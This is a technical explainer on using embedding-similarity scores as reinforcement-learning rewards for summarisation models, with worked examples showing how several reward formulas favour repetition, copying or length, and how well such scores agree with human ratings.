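# Embedding-similarity rewards for summarisation: what they measure and how optimising them departs from human judgement

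## How a similarity score becomes a training signal for a summariser

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer program to write a short text that conveys the main content of a longer one. Extractive programs copy sentences or phrases from the document. Their sentences are as grammatical as the document's, but the programs cannot merge two sentences or make a point in fewer words. Abstractive programs write new sentences. Today they are almost always language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Rephrasing allows tighter summaries, but it can also introduce statements that have no basis in the document.

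Developers usually start by training the summariser on human-written reference summaries. This maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of each word of the reference, given the words before it. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) described two weaknesses of the method in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. First, the model continues human-written text during training but its own text in use, where its errors accumulate. Second, a document has many good summaries, but the likelihood objective favours the exact wording of one.

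Reinforcement learning trains a summariser on whole summaries. The model writes a summary, a scoring function returns a number (the reward), and training makes highly rewarded summaries more probable, so the choice of scoring function strongly affects what the model learns to write. In this setting the model is called the policy, a rule that gives every possible summary a probability. Some scoring functions convert the summary and a comparison text into embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and use the similarity of the two vectors as the reward.

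### What annotators rate

Any such reward stands in for human judgement. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) measured that judgement by asking raters to score summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another, consistency is factual agreement with the document, fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance is the selection of important content. Raters had no separate scale for redundancy and were instructed to lower the relevance score for repetition and excess information. The relevance score therefore combines coverage, meaning how much of the important content a summary conveys, with concision, so a summary that omits important content could get the same score as one that repeats itself.

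Raters also disagree. Agreement among Fabbri and colleagues' three experts was only 0.41 in the first round, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summarisation in several languages, dropped the four-way scheme because agreement in earlier trials was close to zero.

Collecting human ratings also takes a lot of work. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of one yearly research competition would take more than 3,000 hours. *SummEval* contains 12,800 sets of ratings for 100 articles, and reinforcement learning needs far more scores than that. Beken Fikri, Oflazer and Yanıkoğlu (2023), in *Abstractive summarization with deep reinforcement learning using semantic similarity rewards*, trained a Turkish summariser on a dataset with 249,277 training articles.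 Their method scores two summaries per article, so a single pass through the data takes almost half a million scores. Paying people for that many ratings is beyond research budgets, so training of this kind relies on an automatic score.

### Counting shared words

For years the usual automatic score was ROUGE, which Lin designed to evaluate summaries and others later used as a reward. ROUGE-N is the fraction of the N-word sequences in the reference summary that also occur in the candidate. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, so ROUGE-2 rates them equally, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

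Paraphrase is the harder problem. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) show that for the reference "people like foreign cars", two other word-overlap scores, BLEU and METEOR, rank "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". ROUGE-1 does the same, because the wrong sentence shares two of the reference's four words and the right one shares only one. The problem is worse in languages with rich word endings. Beken Fikri and colleagues give two Turkish sentences that both mean "I want to call the embassy" but score 0.25 on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2. ROUGE therefore underrates some good summaries when used for evaluation. When used as a reward, it also pushes the policy towards the reference's vocabulary.

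BERTScore replaces exact matches with graded ones, so "foreign" can count as a partial match for "imported". It uses BERT, a pretrained network, to compute a vector for each word piece that depends on the surrounding words. For each piece of the reference, it finds the most similar piece of the candidate, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Precision is calculated the same way from candidate to reference, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of the two. Unlike the rewards that are the main subject here, BERTScore never forms a vector for a whole sentence.

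### One vector for a whole text

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length vector that a network computes from a sentence or passage, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The network is the embedding model, or encoder. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions or more.

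A pretrained language network does not produce good sentence vectors by itself. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested averaging BERT's output vectors to represent each sentence. On seven collections of sentence pairs with human similarity scores, the cosines between these vectors had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the human scores. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind of word embedding that ignores context, gave 0.61. Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained the network further, and the details of that training determine which sentences the finished encoder scores as similar.

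Sentence-BERT runs the same network separately on each sentence of a pair and averages the outputs into one vector per sentence, u and v. Reimers and Gurevych used two kinds of training data. The first is about a million sentence pairs from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A small classifier predicts the label from u, v and their element-by-element difference |u − v|, and its errors are used to adjust the network. The second is the Semantic Textual Similarity benchmark, 8,628 sentence pairs from captions, news and forums with human scores from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). Training on these pairs reduces the squared difference between the cosine of u and v and the human score. Training on the inference data alone brought the average correlation with human scores to 0.75 for the smaller version of the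 model.

None of this data contains a summary. The people who scored the pairs judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, not whether one text picks out what matters in another. They also mostly looked at single sentences, whereas a summary often has several. A developer who uses such an encoder as a reward hopes that a score for similar meaning will also reflect how good a summary is.

Sentence-BERT is a bi-encoder, which embeds two texts separately and then compares the vectors. A cross-encoder takes both texts as a single input and outputs a similarity score directly, so it can relate individual words in one text to words in the other. Reimers and Gurevych built Sentence-BERT for speed. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 5 seconds with Sentence-BERT, but about 65 hours with a cross-encoder, which needs almost 50 million runs. The difference in compute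 is modest when training a summariser, because the reward compares each summary with only one text, so a cross-encoder needs one run per summary. Beken Fikri and colleagues used both designs as rewards.

### Reference or source document

The comparison text can be the reference summary or the document itself. Beken Fikri and colleagues use the reference; they describe similarity to the "input" in their abstract, but their reward formula contains the human-written summary. With a reference, a person has already decided what is important, but the summariser is also rewarded for matching that person's mistakes. Many references in CNN/DailyMail, the news dataset behind *SummEval*, are bullet points run together, some with links and clickbait left in, and expert raters scored them lower for relevance than summaries from several machine systems.

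A reward based on the source document needs no human-written summary, so it works on any collection of documents. But the document also contains material that a summary should leave out. STRASS, one of the systems in *SummEval*, picks the sentences whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the whole document, after a learned transformation. SUPERT, which scores finished summaries, first extracts the sentences it ranks as most salient and uses them as a makeshift reference. *Reference and Document Aware Semantic Evaluation Methods for Korean Language Summarization* (2020) combines similarity to the human-written reference and similarity to the source document in a single score.

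### Two meanings of "dense"

Papers often recommend these rewards as "dense", a word with two meanings in this literature. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) use it in *Shaping Explanations* to mean a graded score on a complete output. They trained a model to explain exam answers and scored each attempt by its cosine similarity to a tutor's explanation. This score could take intermediate values, whereas a right-or-wrong check would have given only 0 or 1.

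Bae, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization*, would have called a single score per summary sparse. Their system selects sentences one at a time and then rewrites them, so a score for the finished summary arrives only at the end. They therefore scored the partial summary after each added sentence and used the change in score as the reward. If the running scores are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.43, the rewards are 0.30, 0.15 and −0.02. These add up to the final score, so the optimal policy stays the same, but the third sentence now gets a negative reward for lowering the score. Bae and colleagues used ROUGE-L, but cosine similarity would work the same way. Most embedding rewards are dense only in the first sense, with one number per summary.

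### One update with the self-critical method

An embedding reward cannot train the policy directly, even though cosines and neural networks are both smooth functions, because the policy must pick one word from a distribution at each step and ordinary gradients do not pass through that choice. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the value of the reward. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version of reinforcement learning that Paulus and colleagues later applied to summarisation.

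For each article the policy writes two summaries. One comes from sampling: the program draws each token at random according to its probability. The other comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Say the sampled summary has a cosine of 0.84 with the reference and the greedy one 0.82. The loss, which training reduces, is

(greedy reward − sampled reward) × log-probability of the sampled summary

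or −0.02 times the log-probability. Reducing it makes the sampled summary more probable. Had the sample scored 0.79, the factor would have been +0.03 and the update would have made it less probable. The greedy summary serves only as a baseline.

Subtracting a baseline is especially useful when the reward is a cosine similarity. Without it, nearly every sample would receive a reward of around 0.8, which would strongly push up its probability, and the difference between good and bad samples would emerge only after averaging over many of them. Subtracting the baseline reduces this noise. Rennie and colleagues show that it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled text, because the probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1 and the gradient of that sum, multiplied by the baseline, is therefore zero.

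Every token in the sample gets the same factor, so if a summary scores 0.84 but contains one wrong name, the update raises the probability of the wrong name along with the rest.

This method can use different rewards. Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) used BERTScore, and Beken Fikri and colleagues used the similarity of whole summaries. Paulus and colleagues warned that a policy can raise such a score without writing anything more readable or relevant. They therefore trained on a mixed loss, γ × (reinforcement loss) + (1 − γ) × (likelihood loss), where the likelihood loss keeps the policy close to human-written text. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human raters scored the readability of Paulus and colleagues'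 summaries at 7.04 with the mixed loss and 4.18 with the reward alone.

Beken Fikri and colleagues set γ, the weight on the similarity reward, to 0.95, but the human-written reference still influences training more than the reward does when the two cosines differ by only 0.02. In that case, the reward part multiplies the sample's length-averaged log-probability by 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.019. The likelihood part has a weight of 0.05, even if it is also averaged over length.

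### One update with GRPO

The greedy summary is only one possible baseline, and Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, got better results from another without extra computation. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train models on mathematics, the policy writes several outputs for the same input, and the group's rewards supply the baseline for each one. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used groups of four and compared several rewards, including ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Pappone and colleagues used groups of six.

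If four summaries of one article have cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.83, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.0224. The result is the summary's advantage, which determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of every token in that summary, and how strongly.

| Cosine reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
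|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.03 | −1.34 |
| 0.82 | −0.01 | −0.45 |
| 0.84 | +0.01 | +0.45 |
| 0.86 | +0.03 | +1.34 |

Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same advantages. So would four cosines spaced a thousandth apart, except for the effect of a tiny constant. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that this constant stabilises the standard deviation. If a checker marks one of four mathematics answers right and three wrong, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73. A lead of three hundredths in cosine therefore pushes the policy almost as hard as a correct answer does in that example. The size of the update does not depend on whether the 0.86 summary is really better than the 0.84 one or the encoder just happens to score its phrasing higher.

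If all four answers are wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives each an advantage of zero, so they produce no update. Four different summaries almost never have identical cosines, so an embedding reward produces a full-sized update for nearly every article. This makes a graded reward attractive in practice, but risky when the grades are mostly noise.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to inputs whose rewards hardly vary. The advantages in the example would then be the figures in the middle column, and articles with near-identical cosines would get little weight. The drawback, at least in mathematics, is that hard problems the model solves only occasionally also get less weight.

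Normalisation also cancels some common adjustments. Cosine similarities tend to fall within a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues rescale BERTScore with a fixed linear formula to make it easier to read. Under GRPO, this rescaling has no effect if BERTScore is the only reward. Pappone and colleagues instead took each explanation's cosine similarity to the reference, subtracted its similarity to an average embedding from the dataset, and multiplied the result by four. The subtracted amount varies between explanations, so it can change their ranking and disfavour generic ones. The multiplication matters because they added the result to other rewards for a correct answer and for format.

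GRPO then uses the advantages to adjust the policy's token probabilities, limiting how much one batch of samples can move them. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Pappone and colleagues set the limit at 20 per cent, so there is no further gain from raising a token's probability beyond that when the summary's advantage is positive, or from lowering it beyond that when the advantage is negative.

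The last part is the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model training started from. The penalty grows as the policy favours texts that the reference model would rarely produce. *DeepSeekMath* adds it to the loss rather than to the reward. This placement matters because the cosines are so close together that even a small penalty inside the reward could reorder the four summaries before normalisation. The KL penalty does a similar job to the likelihood part of the mixed loss, but it ties the policy to the reference model rather than to human-written summaries, so it can also be used in source-based training.

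Some recent versions omit the KL penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) does so for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so when training on mathematics, where a rule-based checker scores the answers. A policy that drifts during that training must still answer correctly to earn its reward. A cosine similarity reward provides no such check, and the 20 per cent limit applies to each round of updates separately, so the policy can still drift a long way over hundreds of rounds.

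## What the reward formulas favour, worked out mathematically

When a policy drifts during training, it moves towards the summaries its reward scores highest. An embedding reward is a short formula applied to an encoder's vectors, so the formula alone partly shows which summaries those are. When the reward is a large neural network, only experiments can show this.

This example uses an invented local news article of four sentences. Three are about repairs to a bridge, and the encoder gives each the vector (1, 0). The fourth reports that a school is closing and has the vector (0, 1). No real encoder separates topics so cleanly, but the formulas work the same way in hundreds of dimensions. One summary of the article states the bridge news twice. Another has one sentence on the bridge and one on the school, and most readers would prefer it.

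### One cosine for the whole text

The simplest source-based reward is a single cosine between the embeddings of the whole document and the whole summary, cos(f(x), f(y)), where f is the encoder, x the source and y the output. *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning* (Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim, 2022) uses this reward to train a model that shortens single sentences by deleting words.

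If the model deletes nothing, the output y is identical to the input x, so the encoder gives both the same vector and their cosine is 1, the maximum. No output can score higher than this uncut copy with any encoder. A shorter text can score as high only if deleting the words leaves the direction of the vector unchanged. The same is true when x is a whole document and y is its summary, so something other than this reward must keep the output short.

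Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues average the cosine with a fluency reward and a length reward. The length reward is a bell curve centred on the desired number of tokens, with a standard deviation of 40 per cent of that number. For a target of 11 tokens the standard deviation is 4.4, and on a curve scaled to peak at 1, copying a 27-token sentence whole earns about 0.001. The copy therefore loses nearly a full point on length, and at equal fluency almost any 11-token output with a positive cosine scores higher. A twelfth token lowers the length reward by about 0.03, so at equal fluency it raises the overall reward only if the cosine rises by more than that. At 15 tokens the length reward is 0.34 below its peak.

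The length term does not determine which short text scores highest. Suppose a text's vector is the average of its sentence vectors. This is roughly true of Sentence-BERT, which averages over tokens, although each token's vector also depends on its context. The article's vector is then (0.75, 0.25). The summary that gives the bridge news twice has a cosine of 0.949 with it, and the summary that covers both topics has 0.894. With three sentences, the best choice is two on the bridge and one on the school, at 0.990. The cosine is highest when a summary covers the topics in the same proportions as the article, and with only two sentences, the closest match to the article's three-to-one ratio leaves out the school.

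When the reward compares the output with a reference summary, as in Beken Fikri and colleagues' training, the human-written summary itself gets the highest possible score, so copying the source document is not a problem.

### Averaging over pairs of sentences

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, tried a formula that works sentence by sentence and includes an explicit charge for repetition. They called it SimRed, for similarity and redundancy. For a summary with N sentences s and a document with M sentences d, the reward is

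R = α × (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(sᵢ, dⱼ) − (1 − α) × [average of cos(sₖ, sₗ)² over all pairs of summary sentences]

They set the weight α to 0.85 after a pilot study. The similarity half appears to check every summary sentence against every document sentence, but it checks much less than that. If all vectors have length 1, each cosine is a dot product, and dot products distribute over sums:

(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ · dⱼ = (1/N Σᵢ sᵢ) · (1/M Σⱼ dⱼ)

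The right-hand side is a single dot product between the mean summary vector and the mean document vector. It replaces all N × M comparisons, so it loses any information about whether a particular document sentence has a counterpart in the summary. Each summary sentence contributes its own dot product with the document's mean vector, so the highest-scoring sentence is the one whose vector points most nearly towards that mean.

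The article's mean sentence vector is (0.75, 0.25). The summary that repeats the bridge news has a mean vector of (1, 0) and an average similarity of 0.75. Its two sentences have a squared cosine of 1, so its reward is 0.85 × 0.75 − 0.15 × 1, or 0.4875. The summary that covers both topics has a mean vector of (0.5, 0.5) and an average similarity of 0.5. It has no redundancy, so its reward is 0.85 × 0.5, or 0.425. SimRed therefore gives the repetitive summary a higher reward, even after subtracting the full redundancy penalty.

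Which summary scores higher depends on α. The repeated summary gains 0.25α in similarity and loses 1 − α for redundancy, and these are equal at α = 0.8. Below that weight, the summary with both topics scores higher. More generally, if the main topic takes up a share p of the document's sentences, the repeated summary scores higher when α is greater than 1/(p + 0.5). At α = 0.85, this requires the main topic to fill more than about 68 per cent of the document. When α is below two thirds, it never does.

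SimRed needs a minimum summary length, whereas the whole-text cosine needs a maximum. The similarity half of SimRed is an average, so adding a sentence less central than those already in the summary lowers it. If a summary with no sentence pairs counts as having no redundancy, a single sentence about the bridge would score 0.6375, higher than any longer summary of the article. Böhm and colleagues define their rewards only over summaries that already meet a length requirement.

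The idea that central sentences are the important ones predates neural encoders. Ribeiro and Martins de Matos (2014), in *Revisiting Centrality-as-Relevance*, describe two standard ways to measure a passage's centrality: its similarity to the centroid, an artificial passage that represents the average of the source, and its average similarity to all the passages. If the vectors have length 1 and the centroid is their plain average, the identity above shows that both measures give the same ranking, because their scores differ only by a constant factor. Ribeiro and Martins de Matos object to both measures because documents contain side issues, which can shift the centroid or lower the scores of better sentences.

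The formula can also favour a vague sentence when a document is evenly divided between topics. With two sentences on the bridge and two on the school, the mean is (0.5, 0.5). A sentence on either topic scores 0.5, while one whose vector lies halfway between the topics scores 0.71. That sentence might be a good one that reports both pieces of news, or it might say only that the council discussed several local matters. If the encoder gives both versions the same vector, they get the same score. Ribeiro and Martins de Matos instead give each passage a "support set" of its closest neighbours and select the passages that occur in the most sets, so distant passages don't affect the choice.

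Information theory gives a cleaner account of why similarity alone leads to repetition. *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (Peyrard, 2018) treats a text as a probability distribution over units of meaning. Relevance is the average, over the units in the summary, of the logarithm of each unit's probability in the document. Like the similarity half of SimRed, it is highest for a summary made up entirely of the document's most frequent unit. Redundancy is the negative of the summary's entropy, so it is high when the summary concentrates on few units. Relevance minus redundancy equals the negative of the summary's KL divergence from the document, the same kind of quantity as in the KL penalty. Its maximum is zero, reached when the units have the same proportions in the summary as in the document. For the article, the summary with both topics scores −0.21 bits, higher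 than the repeated summary's −0.42.

Peyrard also accounts for what the reader already knows, which a cosine with the source cannot measure. In the simplest version, a unit's importance is its share of the document divided by its share of the reader's background knowledge. Suppose the document is 75 per cent about the bridge and 25 per cent about the school, while a local reader's knowledge of the two subjects is 90 per cent bridge and 10 per cent school. The ideal summary is then 25 per cent bridge and 75 per cent school. A reward computed only from the source and the summary would still push towards the bridge.

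The SimRed results above assume fixed vectors. Böhm and colleagues put a trainable layer on top of their BERT embeddings and fitted it to human ratings. Such a layer can move the topics' vectors relative to each other. If it brought the bridge and school vectors to a cosine of 0.5, the repeated summary would score 0.594 and the balanced one 0.600. The balanced summary scores higher once the cosine exceeds about 0.42, and two sentences from one article may well be that similar without extra training. The example therefore shows a tendency of the formula, not how their system behaved. For their training runs, Böhm and colleagues used another learned reward, which agreed better with the ratings.

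### Best matches in both directions

The averaging in SimRed lets a strong match on one topic make up for having none on another. Best-match formulas avoid this by pairing each item in the document with its closest counterpart in the summary, as BERTScore does with word pieces. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, use such a formula, the Topic-F1 reward, with GRPO. A language model lists the main topics of each source document as short phrases, ten for a news article or five for a scientific abstract, and then lists five for the summary. An encoder embeds the phrases, and a table M records the cosine of every document phrase i with every summary phrase j. From this table they calculate

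Coverage = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Precision = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ Mᵢⱼ

where n and m are the numbers of phrases. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

Applied to the sentences of the constructed article, the formula gives the summary that repeats the bridge news a coverage of 0.75, because three document sentences have a perfect match and the one about the school has none. The summary with both topics gets 1.0. Precision is 1 in both cases, so the final scores are 0.86 and 1. Repeating the bridge news doesn't change the score. A single sentence about the bridge also scores 0.86, because it already matches everything the repeated version can match.

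Coverage of this kind never falls when sentences are added to a summary. Each document sentence is scored by its highest similarity to any summary sentence, and adding another sentence cannot lower that maximum. In *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, Lin and Bilmes (2011) count this as a virtue, together with diminishing returns, meaning that a new sentence adds less to a long summary than to a short one. For functions with both properties, a program that repeatedly picks the sentence with the largest gain reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible score for a given number of sentences. But Lin and Bilmes were selecting sentences within a fixed length budget. Without one, a copy of the whole document has perfect coverage, so again no summary can score higher.

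Lin and Bilmes also show that a cap can discourage repetition, as taking the maximum does. They limit the credit a summary gets for each document sentence to a fraction of what the full document would get for it. Summing similarities without a cap, and without dividing by the number of summary sentences, gives the repeated summary 6 points and the balanced one 4. With a cap of one third, the repeated summary gets 3 and the balanced one 3.33, because the second bridge sentence adds nothing once the first has reached the cap.

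Source-based precision does not stop copying, because a sentence taken from the source matches itself perfectly, however trivial it is. Precision lowers the score only for content foreign to the document. When there are several documents, it can even count against useful content. Li, Xu and colleagues score the summary against each document separately and average the results, which they found in preliminary experiments worked better than merging the topics first. If one document is entirely about the bridge and another entirely about the school, a summary with a sentence on each gets 0.67, because half of it is off-topic for each document. This is still higher than the 0.5 for a summary of one document alone.

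The fixed number of phrases means that the proof about added sentences applies to the matching formula and not strictly to the full Topic-F1 reward. A longer summary still yields five phrases, and a new sentence might displace a good one. On the other hand, padding that leaves the five phrases unchanged costs nothing. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore add a length reward,

exp(−|target length − actual length| / target length)

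In early trials, summaries were up to five times the target length. The length reward is 0.02 at that length and 0.37 at twice the target. An empty summary also gets 0.37, so only the topic reward keeps the policy from writing nothing. How much total reward a long summary loses depends on the weights. Each reward's weight is inversely proportional to its standard deviation in a sample of the training data, and the topic reward's weight is then doubled. If the standard deviations were 0.03 for topics and 0.15 for length, the topic reward would have 91 per cent of the total weight, and a gain of 0.063 in Topic-F1 would offset the loss from writing twice the target length.

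Any score that measures only how much information a summary keeps favours longer summaries, even if it doesn't use embeddings. *Reference-free Summarization Evaluation via Semantic Correlation and Compression Ratio* (Liu, Jia and Zhu, 2022) scores a summary by how much it helps a language model predict the document. In the paper's example, a good summary a quarter as long as the source gets 0.20, and a redundant one at 70 per cent of its length gets 0.33. Taking the harmonic mean of the score and the proportion of text removed changes these to 0.32 and 0.31, which puts the good summary slightly ahead.

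Best-match coverage also treats all document items as equally important unless someone supplies weights. *Hone as You Read* (Bohn and Ling, 2021) supplies them for a program that shortens an article while a person reads it, multiplying each document sentence's best match by an estimate of the reader's interest in that sentence. Sentences that serve the same interest tend to be similar, so once the summary includes one of them, adding a sentence that serves another interest usually raises the score more. Bohn and Ling also write that agreement with human judgement is not enough and, in a condition that applies to every formula here, that one must "be confident that maximizing the metric does not result in garbage".

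### Weighting the central sentences

Chen, Li and King (2021), in *A Training-free and Reference-free Summarization Evaluation Metric*, take the weights from the document itself and combine best matching with a redundancy charge. They designed the score to evaluate finished summaries, but nothing prevents its use as a reward. Like SUPERT, their program builds a makeshift reference, in this case from the document's 12 most central sentences, and it scales their centrality to weights between 0 and 1. Relevance is the same harmonic mean as in Topic-F1, calculated against this reference and with the weights applied to coverage, which Chen and colleagues call recall. The items are both whole sentences and individual word pieces. For redundancy, the program finds each summary item's closest match among the other items of the same summary and averages these cosines. The final score is

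(relevance − λ × redundancy) / (1 + λ), with λ = 0.6

Chen and colleagues also offer a version that counts recall more heavily, since a short summary can easily have high precision while missing most of the content. The extra weight grows with the length of the makeshift reference relative to the summary, up to a limit. With a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.9, the plain harmonic mean is 0.64, and the weighted version gives 0.59 when recall has its maximum weight.

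For the constructed article, a version that uses only whole sentences is enough. *SETSum* (2022), a system for summarising student evaluations of teaching, measures redundancy this way. Average similarity to the document's other sentences can replace the centrality algorithm that Chen and colleagues use. Each bridge sentence then has a centrality of 0.67 and the school sentence has zero, which become weights of 1 and 0. Covering the school therefore adds nothing to recall. The summary with both topics still scores higher, 0.625 against 0.25, but only because its two sentences differ from each other.

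The table gives the scores of five possible summaries under all four formulas. The off-topic sentence has a vector at right angles to both topics, and a one-sentence summary counts as having no redundancy.

| Summary | Whole-text cosine | SimRed, α = 0.85 | Best-match harmonic mean | Centrality and redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge once | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Bridge twice | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
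| Bridge and school | 0.89 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Bridge and an off-topic sentence | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Full copy | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

Only the last formula penalises the copy heavily, and the penalty comes from the article's repetition, not the copy's length. This formula also scores an off-topic sentence higher than a second mention of the bridge, so a policy trained on it could gain by replacing a repetition with something that is not in the document. Best matching ranks the two-sentence summaries sensibly but needs a separate term to control length.

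When Chen and colleagues removed the redundancy term, the score's rank correlation with human redundancy ratings of news summaries fell from 0.41 to 0.37. Removing the centrality weights hardly changed the correlation.

### Two facts about one subject

Two pairs of sentences with the same cosine incur the same redundancy penalty, even if one pair is a restatement and the other contains two separate facts. Suppose a summary says that the bridge will close for six weeks and that the repairs will cost £4 million. A reader may need both facts, but the sentences share a subject, so their cosine might be 0.8, compared with perhaps 0.95 for a true paraphrase. SimRed would subtract 0.096 for the two facts and 0.135 for the paraphrase. Chen and colleagues' formula, with whole sentences only, would subtract 0.30 and 0.36. Under both formulas, the penalty for the two separate facts is more than 70%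 of the penalty for the paraphrase.

The penalty can then lead the policy to drop a useful fact. If the policy replaced the sentence about the cost of the repairs with one whose embedding was orthogonal to that of the closure sentence, the redundancy term would shrink by 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the score would rise as long as relevance fell by less than that. The effect is milder with SimRed because it has a smaller weight and squares the similarities, which shrinks moderate ones more than high ones. Squaring also discards the sign, so two sentences with a cosine of −1 would incur the same penalty as two identical ones.

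Embedding similarity can also miss redundancy. *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization using Pointwise Mutual Information* (2021) points out that two sentences can differ in meaning and still be redundant if one entails the other. "The bridge will stay shut until June" makes "The bridge is shut" unnecessary, but an encoder may not place them close together. The paper's method measures redundancy by how much the probability a language model assigns to one sentence rises when the other is given as context. This captures dependence between sentences that a symmetric similarity measure may miss, but it requires running a language model for every pair.

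Lin and Bilmes reward diversity instead of penalising redundancy. They noted that subtracting redundancy usually breaks the guarantee that lengthening a summary never lowers its score. Their program sorts the document's sentences into clusters, adds up the importance of the selected sentences in each cluster, takes the square root of each sum and adds the roots together. In their example, the summary already contains a sentence of importance 4, which gives a total of 2. Adding a sentence of importance 9 from the same cluster would raise the total to √13, about 3.6, whereas adding one of importance 4 from a new cluster would raise it to 4. A second fact about the bridge still earns credit under this design, but so does a second copy of the first fact. The only drawback of repetition is the space it takes up.

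## Do similarity scores agree with human ratings of finished summaries?

The bridge-and-school example used invented vectors. To test a score on real text, researchers usually ask people to rate a fixed set of finished summaries, then measure how well the ratings agree with the scores for the same summaries. Most of these researchers wanted a good evaluation score rather than a reward, but their results matter for training too.

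### Agreement within a document and across systems

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) give formulas for the two usual measures of agreement between scores and human ratings. In their data, 25 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. For the summary-level correlation, they correlate the 25 scores with the 25 human ratings for each article, then average the 100 results. For the system-level correlation, they average each system's scores and ratings over all the articles, then correlate the 25 pairs of averages.

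The summary-level figure matters more for training because both the self-critical method and GRPO compare summaries of the same article. A score that ranks systems correctly on average can still be wrong about which of four summaries of an article is best.

Suppose system A always writes better summaries than system B, and its cosine similarity is higher than B's by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across articles. If these differences are normally distributed, A scores higher on only 63 per cent of articles. When scores are averaged over 100 articles, A scores higher more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

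Real scores show the same gap between system-level and summary-level correlation. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' grades for summaries with human scores. For the smaller of the two grading models, the correlation was 0.80 at the system level and 0.36 at the summary level. The best set-up reached 0.98 and 0.65.

### Cosine to the reference on 2,500 news summaries

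In 2019 Böhm and colleagues ran the summary-level test on several possible rewards. They used ratings that Chaganty and colleagues had collected for 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each article has four machine summaries and one human-written reference. Five crowd workers rated each summary for fluency, redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale from −1 to 1. Böhm and colleagues used only the average overall rating, so we can't tell from their figures whether a score tracks redundancy in particular.

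They calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each summary and the reference using two encoders, BERT without further training and an older sentence encoder called InferSent. Spearman correlation compares how the similarity scores and the human ratings rank the summaries, and ignores the size of the differences.

| Score | Spearman correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
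| InferSent cosine | 0.329 | 0.417 | 0.460 |
| BERT cosine | 0.312 | 0.440 | 0.484 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.317 | 0.409 | 0.444 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 0.392 | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.408 | 0.444 |

The embeddings score only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than ROUGE-1. BLEU-3, which counts shared sequences of up to three words, scores between the two cosine measures.

The last two columns come from a test closer to what a reward has to do. Böhm and colleagues call a summary good if its average rating is at least 0.5 and it ranks in the top two of the five for its article. Precision is the share of summaries marked as good by a score that meet this definition, and recall is the share of good summaries that the score marks as good. With the BERT cosine, 56 per cent of the summaries marked as good did not meet the definition.

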